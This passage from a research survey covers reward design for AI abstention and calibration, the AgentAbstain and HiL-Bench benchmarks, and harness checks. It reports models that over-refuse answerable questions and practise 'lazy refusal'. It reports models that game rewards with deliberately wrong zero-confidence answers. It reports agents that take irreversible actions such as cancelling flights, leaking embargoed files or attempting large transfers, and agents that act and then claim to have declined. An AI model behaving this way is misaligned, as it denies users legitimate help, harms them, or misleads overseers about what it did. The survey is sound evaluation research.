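- A wrong answer earns −*q*².

If the answer is right with probability *p*, the average reward is

*p*[1 − (1 − *q*)²] − (1 − *p*)*q*² = 2*pq* − *q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

The last term is zero when *q* = *p* and reduces the expected reward otherwise, so the model does best by stating its true probability of being right. Its expected reward is then *p*², which rises with *p*, so the model also gains from choosing the answer most likely to be right. An answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.64 if the model states 0.8, and one with a 30% chance has an expected reward of 0.09 if the model states 0.3. Stating 0.9 for the weaker answer would lower its expected reward to −0.27.

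Without the point for a right answer, a model can get the maximum reward of zero by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating a confidence of 0. This happened when Damani and colleagues trained a model on the confidence penalty alone, and accuracy fell to zero.

If a logarithmic penalty replaces the squared one, a deliberately wrong answer stated with zero confidence gets a higher reward than an honest attempt when *p* is below about 0.65. In a simple guessing game with few clues, a model trained with the logarithmic penalty gave an invalid answer almost every time. This didn't happen on a realistic set of questions, where accuracy was 59.5% with the logarithmic penalty and 62.1% with the squared one.

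The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B and 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions so that the model would often be unsure. The table shows results on standard HotpotQA questions and averages over six other question sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

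| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Other tasks: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| With confidence penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Accuracy seems to have stayed about the same with the penalty as with the right-or-wrong reward. On HotpotQA, the penalty greatly improved calibration and lowered accuracy by about one point. On the other tasks, accuracy was two points higher, but this gain wasn't consistent. Training on 15,000 mathematics problems instead raised accuracy on mathematics from 56.1% to 72.7%, compared with 72.9% for the right-or-wrong reward. Accuracy on other tasks rose from 47.8% to 50.9%, compared with 52.5% for the right-or-wrong reward. With two other base models, the differences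 were at most 1.5 points.

These models always answer, so they have no abstention rate. To make them abstain, the harness would have to reject answers whose stated confidence fell below a threshold, and the best threshold would vary between tasks. On SimpleQA, the model trained on HotpotQA was correct 12% of the time with a calibration error of 0.34, so it must have been mostly overconfident. On a test of common sense, it was correct 91% of the time with an error of 0.30, so it must have been mostly underconfident. A single threshold would either accept too many wrong SimpleQA answers or reject too many correct common-sense ones.

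When the model could answer the same question several times, weighting each answer's vote by its stated confidence did give higher accuracy, averaged over seven datasets, than a simple majority vote. The gain came from the same number of attempts, but generating several answers per question takes extra compute.

### Rewarding shorter reasoning

A model working on an underspecified task can save computation by stopping as soon as it detects that information is missing. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning models typically detected the gap within the first quarter of their reasoning but kept going. By contrast, the 83 people in an experiment took about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones.

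The researchers designed a reward, called SURE, that reduces this wasted reasoning:

reward = 0.5 + 0.5*a* − 0.5(*n* − *k*)/*n*.

Here *a* is 1 if the final response is right and 0 otherwise. Abstaining counts as right when the question is unanswerable. The reasoning has *n* sentences, and *k* is the position of the first one that mentions missing information, as judged by another language model. If no sentence does, there is no deduction.

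Suppose a model is asked for the total cost of a purchase and identifies in sentence 10 of its reasoning that the price is missing. Its reward is 0.917 if it abstains after sentence 12 but 0.625 if it continues to sentence 40 before abstaining.

Tsvilodub and colleagues trained four reasoning models, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and three models of about 4 billion parameters each from the Qwen3, Phi-4 and Nemotron families. They trained on questions from AbstentionBench and from QuestBench, a set of school mathematics problems with one fact removed. About 60% of the questions were unanswerable, and the prompt warned that information might be missing. On new questions from the same two sources, abstention recall rose by 14.7 points on average, accuracy on answerable questions fell by about three points, and reasoning became 44% shorter.

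It is doubtful, however, that rewarding efficiency caused the better abstention. The researchers also trained models on correctness alone, and on correctness with a general penalty for length. Both rewards counted abstaining on an unanswerable question as correct. These are the results for the 4B models on AbstentionBench:

| Training | Recall, subjective or false premise | Recall, other | Accuracy, subjective or false premise | Accuracy, other |
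|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 69% | 64% | 72% |
| SURE | 61% | 77% | 66% | 72% |
| Correctness only | 73% | 85% | 56% | 69% |
| Correctness and length penalty | 73% | 84% | 57% | 64% |

Rewarding correctness alone improved abstention more than SURE did. SURE kept accuracy higher on these questions, but across both sources and all four models, the two rewards lowered accuracy by similar amounts, two points for correctness alone and three for SURE. SURE's clearest benefit is shorter reasoning. On unanswerable questions, it cut the average length from 1,261 tokens to 591, compared with 1,170 for correctness alone.

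The loss in accuracy may also grow with longer training. In a separate comparison on school mathematics, the three 4B models got 92–95% of answerable problems right partway through SURE training and 72–76% at the end. A drop this large is hard to reconcile with the three-point average, so the two sets of figures may come from different questions.

The trained models performed about as well as before on five other benchmarks, including HotpotQA and a broad test of academic knowledge. These results only measure how well the models answer, so it is still unknown whether their improved abstention carries over to unfamiliar tasks.

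### Declining too often

Models trained this way can learn to decline questions they could answer, and small changes to the reward can cause this. When Wei and colleagues raised Llama's reward for declining from 0 to 0.5, refusals on CRAG rose from 24% to 34%, and correct answers fell from 57% to 50.5%. When they replaced the language model that graded the answers with a simple rule-based checker, the trained model declined about 96% of the questions and got almost none right. Such a checker presumably marks correct answers as wrong when the wording differs, which makes attempts look worse than they are.

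An older method, R-Tuning, trains a model to say "I don't know" to questions it got wrong in all of many attempts. In Wei and colleagues' test, a model trained this way on CRAG declined to answer 91% of GSM8K problems, and its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 83% to 2.4%.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied when a model stops answering altogether. One of their experiments used a 1.5-billion-parameter model that got about 70% of its school mathematics answers right. They gave it a fixed reward for "I don't know" and another for a right answer. Raising the reward for declining led to a tipping point, rather than the ideal outcome of the model giving up the hardest problems first. The model kept answering while attempts earned more on average than declining. When declining earned sufficiently more, every run ended with the model answering at most 20% of problems, so it must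 have been declining many that it could solve. The paper's analysis suggests that this happens because each training step on one problem also changes how the model responds to others.

Search agents have another reason to decline too often, since refusing takes less work than a multi-step search. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) calls this "lazy refusal" and adjusts the reward to counter it. The reward for declining is small on questions the model can usually answer, and it shrinks further when the model has been refusing too many questions overall.

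SURE did not eliminate the problem either. After training, the Qwen model declined 18% of answerable questions. Without the untrained model's rate, it is unclear how much of this the training caused. Qwen did worse with the monitor that Liu and colleagues had used successfully on a DeepSeek model. It declined 33% of answerable questions, and its abstention on unanswerable ones did not improve.

### Learning only the wording of doubt

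Models might also learn to express doubt that has little to do with whether they are right. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that stated confidence may reflect "learned rhetoric" instead of internal uncertainty. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) offers some evidence of this in models without special training. For Gemma 3 on SimpleQA, whether the model chose to answer accounted for about 35% of the variation in one measure of confidence, while whether it was right accounted for 0.2%. Still, models' decisions to decline carried some information, since they declined more often on questions they had got wrong in all 16 combinations of model, dataset and prompt.

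The evidence is better for models trained to state their confidence accurately. If a model had learned only how to word its confidence, its stated confidence would separate right answers from wrong ones no better than chance (an AUROC of 0.5). Training with the confidence penalty raised AUROC to 0.69 on HotpotQA and 0.68 on other tasks.

Damani and colleagues also tested whether writing out doubts helps. When they prompted the model trained on the right-or-wrong reward to analyse its uncertainty, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the confidence penalty had an error of 0.09 even when told to skip the analysis. So most of the improvement came from the reward, not the written doubts.

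*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) similarly finds that models' internal activations contain a signal of uncertainty before calibration training, and that the training makes stated confidence follow this signal more closely.

An AUROC of 0.69 is still weak, and part of it may come from the model recognizing which questions look hard. The confidence figures are also inconsistent on unfamiliar tasks. When Damani and colleagues' model gave several conflicting answers to the same question, the average confidences it assigned to those answers often added up to more than 1, although at most one could be right.

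A model may not act on its confidence estimates even when they are accurate, as Wang and colleagues found. The confidence penalty trains only the confidence estimate, so the model or its harness still needs a rule for when to decline.

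## Agents that should stop before acting (AgentAbstain)

Users can check or ignore a wrong answer from a model that only answers questions, but an agent with tools may already have deleted a file or sent a payment by the time anyone reads its reply. The agent also can't always decide at the start whether to decline. For example, a request to clean up a temporary folder looks harmless until the agent opens the folder and finds files marked "do not delete". AbstentionBench covers neither problem because it consists of single questions.

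*AgentAbstain*, a benchmark from July 2026, covers both. Its main conclusion is that the ability to stop is largely independent of skill at tasks, so agents won't learn to stop just by becoming more capable, but its data support a weaker claim.

### Two versions of each task

The benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments, such as a mailbox, a shop's order system and a flight-booking service. The tasks in each pair differ by one change to the instruction, the tools or the data, which makes it wrong to carry out the second task. In one pair, the first task is to find the boarding pass for booking STN-48291 in a mailbox and save the attached ticket. The second task omits the booking number, and the mailbox holds several boarding passes, so the agent should ask which one the user means.

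The changes are of eight kinds. The last column averages the 17 tested models' published scores for each kind.

| Reason to stop | Example | Paired accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Missing detail | Send "the patient's record", with no patient named | 51% |
| Ambiguous action | "Clean up my Gmail": archive, delete or unsubscribe? | 39% |
| Conflicting constraints | Find a nonstop flight with at least one stop | 33% |
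| High stakes | Post my salary details to the company's Slack channel | 36% |
| Missing tool | Send a Slack message using only email tools | 67% |
| Tool failure | The only search tool that could find the record keeps failing | 56% |
| Conflicting evidence | The user says 2 pm and the calendar says 3 pm | 28% |
| Emerging risk | The temporary folder holds files marked "do not delete" | 55% |

In the first five kinds (166 pairs), the agent can see the problem before using any tool. In the other 97 pairs, the problem appears only in a tool's output.

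An agent can stop by refusing or by asking for clarification. About half the tasks require an action that changes something, such as sending an email. To pass the version of these tasks where it should stop, the agent must not take the critical action and must tell the user that it has stopped. A program checks the tool calls, and GPT-5.4 judges the final message. The other tasks require only a report, so GPT-5.4's judgment alone determines whether the agent passes.

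Paired accuracy is the share of pairs in which the agent handles both versions correctly. An agent that always acts fails every second version, and one that always refuses fails every first version, so both score 0%. An agent that ignores the content and acts with probability *p* passes both versions with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 25%. Each of these agents could score up to 50% on a plain average over all the tasks.

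### Cancelling the flight first

Suppose a traveller tells an agent to "cancel the outbound flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure". The agent should check that such a seat is available before cancelling. *AgentAbstain* describes agents that cancelled first, found nothing suitable, and then told the traveller the rebooking had failed.

We can use the reasoning about when to decline to show how much the order matters. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a suitable seat exists. Getting it is worth 1, keeping the old flight is worth 0, and having no flight is worth −9.

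- Cancelling first is worth 0.9 − 0.1 × 9 = 0.
- Checking first, and cancelling only if there is a seat, is worth 0.9, minus the small cost of a search.

The agent gains nothing on average by cancelling first, even though it is 90% sure. A single search removes the risk, and the agent doesn't have to give up the task.

In the recorded case, the rebooking instructions contradicted each other, so the agent could have found the problem just by reading the request. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction. Their final messages were accurate, but the traveller no longer had a flight. A test that judged only those messages could have counted these runs as successful abstentions.

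### Results for 17 models

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest paired accuracy, 59.5%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.4%. The average was 45.7%. GPT-4o, the oldest commercial model tested, scored lowest with 33.0%. On average, the models passed 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and 59.1% of those where they should stop.

The researchers sorted the runs in which the agent should have stopped into four outcomes:

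- In 59.9%, the agent took no critical action and said it was stopping.
- In 17.8%, it took no critical action but didn't say that anything was wrong.
- In 19.7%, it carried on as if nothing were wrong.
- In 2.6%, or 115 runs, it acted and then claimed to have declined.

The last outcome is rare overall, but GPT-5.1 produced it in about 10% of the runs where it should have refrained from changing something.

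The silent runs count as failures because they leave the user with nothing to act on, but they do no direct damage. Counting them as successes would raise the best paired accuracy to 74.7%. Some outcomes were harmless only by luck. Three models tried to transfer $5,000,000 from an account that held $4,825.33, and the payment failed only because the balance was too low.

Models stopped about as often when asked to change something (58.5%) as when asked to write a report (61.8%). Under the rule for declining, a model should be more cautious when errors are more serious, but these models showed no sign of this. Wang and colleagues' models similarly hardly responded to larger penalties.

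Scores depended more on the kind of problem than on when it became visible. Agents did best when a tool was missing or returned an error, and worst when they had to notice that two pieces of information contradicted each other.

### Continuing after the warning

For the three kinds of problem that appear midway through a task, the researchers located the first tool result that contained the warning sign. Agents stopped correctly in 62.6% of these runs. In 27.6% they continued after the sign had appeared, in 8.6% they never came across it, and in 1.2% they acted too early to have seen it. So in 74% of the failures, the warning sign had already appeared.

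The researchers conclude that these agents usually noticed the warning but did not comply with it. Some cases fit this conclusion. In one, GPT-5.4 remarked that a file was confidential and under embargo, said it would write only an internal-style analysis, and then revealed the contents. This resembles Liu and colleagues' finding that models often detect a flaw in a problem and answer anyway.

But a model can receive a warning without recognizing it. In another task, a GPS log put the user in two places about 7 km apart within ten minutes. None of the models examined treated this as an error in the data, and some said the user was probably travelling. The models may have failed to notice an error, but their reading may also have been reasonable, since 7 km in ten minutes is 42 km/h, an ordinary speed for a car. The 74% therefore doesn't show that agents understood the information they had.

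Runs in which the sign never appeared made up at most about 3% of runs for the GPT-5 models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but 8–20% for the rest, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. In these runs, the agent needed to look further before deciding, so telling it to be more cautious might not have helped.

### Is stopping independent of skill?

The claim of independence rests largely on the correlation, for each model, between passing the first task in a pair and passing the second. This correlation averaged −0.10 and ranged from −0.24 to 0.02. A model's ability to do a task therefore barely predicts whether it will stop when that task goes wrong.

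This correlation is calculated across tasks within a single model, so it can't show whether more capable models are better at stopping. It could also be negative because a model is more willing to act in some situations than in others, which helps on the task it should complete and hurts on the paired task where it should stop.

The acting score is also a poor measure of skill. An agent passes if it makes the required tool calls and doesn't decline, even if the contents of a report it writes are wrong. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest acting score, slightly above the more advanced Gemini 3.1 Pro, probably in part because it rarely declined anything.

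A better comparison separates how well a model tells the two kinds of task apart from how ready it is to act. The researchers did this with a measure from signal detection theory,

*d*′ = *z*(share declined when it should stop) − *z*(share declined when it should act),

where *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A model that declines equally often in both cases has a *d*′ of 0. The values ran from 0.99 for GPT-4o to 2.06 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Under the measure's usual assumptions, these correspond to AUROCs of about 0.76 and 0.93.

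| Model | Acts when it should | Stops when it should | Paired accuracy | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.5% | 65.6% | 49.7% | 1.46 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% | 1.73 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% | 1.49 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% | 2.06 |
| GPT-5 | 74.6% | 69.8% | 49.6% | 1.39 |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.4% | 61.1% | 52.5% | 1.78 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 82.4% | 52.1% | 41.4% | 1.27 |
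| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 87.0% | 42.8% | 36.9% | 1.32 |

The newer GPT and DeepSeek models stopped less often than their predecessors because they were more inclined to act on either kind of task. GPT-5.5 distinguishes the two kinds better than GPT-5 does, and DeepSeek's ability to distinguish them hardly changed. The drop in stopping may therefore be weaker evidence than it seems that progress at tasks doesn't carry over to stopping.

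The Claude and Gemini models improved mainly by stopping more often when they should. The researchers present these gains as trends across generations, but Haiku and Flash are also their makers' lighter models, so size may explain part of the improvement. The more capable models tended to be better at telling when to stop, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-5. Training can make a model more or less ready to act.

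Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same paired accuracy, but Opus was the only model that did better at stopping than at acting, while Gemini leaned strongly toward acting. They also differed in which pairs they passed. Of the pairs that both completed, Gemini alone passed 35 and Opus alone passed 36.

Which model is preferable depends on how harmful it is to fail to stop and how often tasks require stopping. If half of tasks require it, as in the benchmark, Opus is preferable once failing to stop is slightly more harmful than failing to act. If only one task in ten requires it, failing to stop has to be about nine times as harmful. Ordinary requests are probably closer to the second case, so the benchmark's even split may make cautious models look better than they would be in ordinary use.

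### Prompts, harnesses and repeated runs

Adding instructions to the prompt changed the scores about as much as switching to a better model. AgentAbstain tested a mild version, which said the agent may ask or decline if something important is unclear, and a strict version, which listed checks to make before acting. Gemini 3 Flash's paired accuracy rose from 40% to 56% with the mild version and to 63% with the strict one, above Gemini 3.1 Pro's score without it. Flash completed fewer of the tasks it should have done, 85% instead of 92%. DeepSeek V4 Pro's paired accuracy rose from 37% to 58% with the strict version, and it completed about as many tasks as before.

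The same instructions made Claude Opus 4.7 worse. With the strict version, it declined 41% of the tasks it should have done, up from 19%, and its paired accuracy fell from 59% to 51%. The researchers also wrote the strict version knowing all eight reasons to stop, which gave it an unfair advantage.

The harness also had a large effect. Kimi K2.5 rose from 33.5% to 45.4% when the researchers moved it to OpenAI's harness, and Claude Opus 4.7 reached 64.1% in an open-source one, although the service that ran the model also changed. So 60%, which no model exceeded in the main test, isn't a fixed limit.

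Each model attempted each task only once in that test, and the margin of error for paired accuracy is about 5.5 points either way. When the researchers ran GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.5 three times each, outcomes varied between runs for 20% of the pairs with GPT-5.5 and 33% with Kimi K2.5. Both models' overall scores moved by only about three points, so the averages are more reliable than the results for individual tasks.

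GPT-5.4 also wrote the tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked them, so two of the tested models helped build the test. Human reviewers judged over 90% of the sampled pairs to be well designed but didn't attempt the tasks, so there is no human score for comparison. Some labels also depend on convention. For example, an agent told to "finalize" a draft email fails if it saves the draft without asking, even though saving is the safer interpretation.

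Possible bias in the judge is a smaller concern. The judge, GPT-5.4, was told whether each agent was supposed to stop, but it agreed with the human majority on 97% of 277 responses. Judges from two other model families gave similar scores.

The newest models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, date from the first half of 2026. The results therefore don't cover Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

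### A check before the tool call

An instruction in the prompt works only if the model follows it. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) puts the check in the harness instead, where it can block a tool call the model has already chosen.

In one example, a user asks the agent to give Sarah a $500 bonus, and the company employs two Sarahs. The first check blocks the payment because the employee number and the reason, which the payment tool requires, are missing. It lists both so that the agent can ask for them. The second check uses a separate model, GPT-4o, to read the conversation and decide whether the user has approved this payment. The third check runs after the payment and looks for a new entry in the ledger. If there is none after five tries, the agent has to report that it couldn't confirm the payment.

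Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested seven models on 144 simulated requests about staff records and computer servers. In 120 of them, something was missing, unconfirmed or unapproved. The other 24 were safe requests that the user had explicitly approved. Results for four of the models follow.

| Model | Set-up | Stopped or flagged a risky request | Completed an approved request |
|---|---|---|---|
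| GPT-4o | No policy | 53% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | Prompt only | 83% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | With checks | 90% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No policy | 51% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Prompt only | 63% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | With checks | 88% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | No policy | 62% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Prompt only | 76% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | With checks | 90% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No policy | 80% | 46% |
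| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Prompt only | 82% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | With checks | 91% | 92% |

With the checks, every model handled more of the risky requests correctly, and six of the seven also completed more of the approved ones. The small Llama model with the checks stopped or flagged more risky requests than any larger model did without them, but GPT-4o made part of the decision for it, so the result isn't due to the small model alone.

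The checks may not explain all of the improvement. The prompt used with them also included an instruction not to ask again if the user had already approved the action, which the prompt-only version lacked. GPT-4o's rise from 4% to 92% on approved requests could come mostly from that instruction. A fair test would add it to the prompt-only version. The agents with no policy were also at a disadvantage on risky requests, because their prompt included instructions to work efficiently and not delay. And with only 24 approved requests, each one changes the score by about four points.

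The checks also catch only the problems their designers anticipated. If the agent guessed which Sarah the user meant, it would fill in an employee number, and a check for blank fields would let the payment through to the approval check. None of the three checks looks for disagreements between sources, and agents did worst on that problem in *AgentAbstain*.

*HERA* (Luo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to keep extending such protections. The system changes the environment to make solvable tasks impossible, then uses the agent's failures to revise the harness and to create new tasks that target the same weaknesses.

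*AgentAbstain* and the test of the checks both end when the agent asks its question. An agent that asks which Sarah should get the bonus therefore passes, even if it would have paid the wrong one after the user replied.

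## Coding agents that can ask a person for help (HiL-Bench)

Testing whether asking helps an agent finish its work requires answering the agent's questions and then checking the finished work. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers, released HiL-Bench in April 2026 to do this. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) found in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* that agents solved most tasks when they had all the facts, but few when they had to ask for some of them. Scores have since risen steeply, though it is unclear how much of the rise comes from better asking.

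### Gaps that emerge during the work

HiL-Bench has 300 tasks. Half come from SWE-Bench Pro and require changes to the code of a real software project. The other half come from BIRD and require an SQL database query that answers a question written in plain English. Annotators edited each task to create three to five gaps in the information, 1,131 in all.

In 42% of the gaps, a necessary detail is missing. For example, the agent has to count "quick pit stops" in racing data, but nothing defines "quick". Another 36% are ambiguous, such as a filter for "countries in the Middle East", which could cover different countries for different users. The other 22% are contradictions, such as a question about schools in northern California that names schools in the south.

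Each gap has one correct resolution, which the agent can't find in its files or easily guess. A missing port number wouldn't qualify if the answer were the usual 8080, because an experienced developer would try that first. The researchers also kept only tasks that models passed at most 5% of the time when they couldn't ask anyone, and that at least one model could nearly always pass when given the missing details.

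Being able to ask was therefore bound to help. HiL-Bench can show how well different models ask, but not whether asking helps more than scaling up the model in ordinary work, because the selection removed tasks on which a stronger model could have inferred the missing details.

Most gaps become visible only after the agent starts work. For instance, an agent asked about "overcrowded" schools may have to search the database before it finds that nothing there defines the word. When Trinh and colleagues removed Claude Opus 4.6's access to the databases but still let it ask questions, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%.

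A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, simulates the person. It compares each question with a list of the task's gaps. If the question targets a gap, the agent receives the resolution. Otherwise, it receives only "irrelevant question". Each question can resolve at most one gap, and one that is too broad resolves none, although a real colleague might answer it in full.

In a check against human labels, Llama recognized 91% of valid questions. At that rate, an agent that asked one valid question about each of four gaps and never rephrased would get all four answers only about 69% of the time. Some of the failures below may therefore come from the simulated person rather than the agent.

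### Scoring the questions

Trinh and colleagues score the questions with two measures. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a real gap, and recall is the share of gaps that the agent resolves by asking. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

In the paper's example, a task has five gaps and an agent finds four of them by asking 50 questions. Its recall is 80%, but its precision is only 8% (4/50). Ask-F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 2 × 0.08 × 0.8 / 0.88, or 14.5%. Their ordinary average would be 44%. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower figure, so an agent can't get a high score by flooding the user with questions.

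Ask-F1 weights precision and recall equally, but the tasks are designed so that an agent must resolve every gap to solve them correctly. If a task has four gaps, an agent that asks eight questions and finds all four gets the same Ask-F1 (67%) as an agent that asks two questions and finds two, but only the first can complete the task. The researchers therefore also report Pass@3, the share of tasks that an agent solves in at least one of three runs.

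### Results with and without all the facts

The agents ran in SWE-agent, an open-source coding harness. The table compares Pass@3 when the agents had full information with Pass@3 when they had to decide what to ask.

| Model | Tasks | All facts given | Has to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Database | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | Database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
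| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Coding | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Coding | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Coding | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

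Opus 4.6 did best on the database tasks, but even there its pass rate fell from 90.7% to 39.3%. The drop is large partly because an agent fails a task if it misses even one gap. If an agent has a 61% chance of finding each of four gaps, it finds all four in about 14% of runs. Over three runs, it has about a 36% chance of finding all four at least once. That is close to Opus's 39.3%, so its moderate rate of missed gaps can explain nearly all of the drop.

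This calculation assumes that gaps and runs are independent, which isn't true of every model. GPT-5.4 passed 17% of the database tasks while finding only 23% of the gaps, so it must have asked thoroughly on some tasks and hardly at all on others.

On the coding tasks, no model found more than about 36% of the gaps. Gemini and Opus found a much smaller share than on the database tasks, while the two GPT models found a somewhat larger share. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models know ordinary programming practice so well that they fill a gap with a common pattern without noticing that anything is missing. An undefined term in an unfamiliar database is easier to notice. This could explain the results for Gemini and Opus, but not those for the GPT models.

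### How the model families failed

The two GPT models asked too few questions to have much chance of succeeding. On database tasks, which have four gaps on average, GPT-5.3 Codex asked 1.0 question per task and GPT-5.4 asked 1.7. Gemini asked 6.6, but nearly two-thirds of its questions did not address a gap. Opus asked between four and five questions per task in both domains, but on coding tasks only about a quarter of them addressed a gap.

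The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4 classify over 3,600 failed runs. The GPT models mostly failed by acting confidently on wrong assumptions. When asked to find mentorship badges, GPT-5.4 dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for any badge. In another run, it built its query on a column that, according to the documentation, did not exist in the database.

Claude more often noticed that something was wrong. In a post announcing *HiL-Bench*, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) reported that Claude recognized it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway in 45% of its "alignment failures", in which an agent pursues the wrong goal or makes something up. That was nine of 20 database runs in which Claude could not ask for help. When it could ask, the figure was eight of 20. The pattern resembles earlier findings that models notice a flaw and continue, but it rests on very few cases.

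When Gemini could ask for help, its tool-use failures from wrong inputs fell from 19 to 14, and runs in which it never made the crucial tool call fell from 28 to three. Wrong inputs rose from 38% to 82% of its tool-use failures only because the other failures nearly disappeared. Trinh and colleagues concluded that access to a person prompts Gemini to act, but mostly incorrectly. If the two sets of runs were of similar size, asking helped Gemini more than the paper suggests.

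### Training a model to ask

Elfeki and colleagues concluded that models ask badly because of their training, not a lack of ability. To test this, they fine-tuned the open model Qwen3 32B. The model earned a reward of 0.3 for each question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. At the end of the task, it also earned a reward equal to the share of gaps it had found.

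Suppose a task has four gaps and the model asks five questions, three on target and two wasted. Its reward is 3 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.1 + 3/4 = 1.45. If a further question has probability *p* of resolving the last gap, it changes the expected reward by

*p*(0.3 + 0.25) − 0.1(1 − *p*) = 0.65*p* − 0.1,

which is positive when *p* is above about 0.15. The reward therefore encourages the model to ask even when it only faintly suspects a gap. It pays nothing for completing the task.

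The researchers trained one version of the model on 120 database tasks and another on 120 coding tasks, then tested on 30 new tasks in each domain. A copy of the paper on Scale's website, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues' *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, has charts with these results:

| Test tasks | Ask-F1 before | Ask-F1, trained on the other domain | Ask-F1, trained on the same domain | Pass@3 before | Pass@3, trained on the same domain |
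|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | 18% | 30% | 46% | 11% | 24% |
| Coding | 4% | 12% | 21% | 1% | 7% |

The reward depended only on the agent's questions, so the higher pass rates are good evidence that better asking led to more solved tasks. However, there were only 30 test tasks, so a gain of 13 points is about four tasks and a gain of six points is about two.

After training, Qwen's pass rate on database tasks was higher than GPT-5.4's 17% and GPT-5.3 Codex's 5%, but well below Gemini's and Opus's. The comparison is rough because the models weren't all tested on the same set of tasks, but it suggests that a little training in asking for help can make up for a large gap in general ability when missing facts are the obstacle.

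A little under half of the improvement in Ask-F1 carried over to the domain the model hadn't trained on. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it can't resolve alone. But in both domains, every task has several gaps and the simulated person answers only narrow questions. A model that had only learned to expect gaps and ask about one detail at a time would also improve in both.

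Adding tasks with nothing missing would help distinguish these explanations. A model that had learned to detect uncertainty would ask few questions on them, while one that had learned the format would keep asking. *AgentAbstain* includes a normal version of every task for a similar reason.

### The effect of instructions

Instructions can change how much agents ask, even without any training. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, May 2026) ran HiL-Bench tasks in the harnesses that developers use. With the default settings, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex passed 7% of tasks, and Claude Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's Claude Code passed 3%. Some of these harnesses discourage or block questions once the agent moves from planning to writing code.

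The researchers then added the benchmark's own tool for asking questions and detailed instructions on when and how to ask. Codex rose to 53%, but Claude Code rose only to 15%. Codex responded most to being told that it had to ask or it would fail the task, which raised its average from 0.5 to 4.7 questions per attempt. Claude Code responded more to a rule against inferring answers from the existing code.

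GPT-5.5's pass rate ranged from 7% to 53% depending on its harness and instructions. The higher figure overstates how well it detects missing information, because telling an agent that it will fail without asking reveals that something is missing. A user who gave the same instruction with every request would presumably get many unnecessary questions.

### The leaderboard in December 2026

Scale's research group maintains a public ranking, which Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 led in December 2026 with a score of 79.67, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.33 and Grok 4.7 with 76.00. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the four models in the original experiments, scored 38.33. The text that accompanies the ranking, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, still lists Opus 4.6 as the best model, with a combined Pass@3 of 24%.

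The scores in the ranking are almost certainly Pass@3 as well. Most of them equal a whole number of tasks out of 300 (79.67% is 239 tasks), which would be unlikely if they were Ask-F1 scores. The ranking scores for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3 Codex are also nearly the same as their Pass@3 in the paper, where their Ask-F1 was 34% and 28%.

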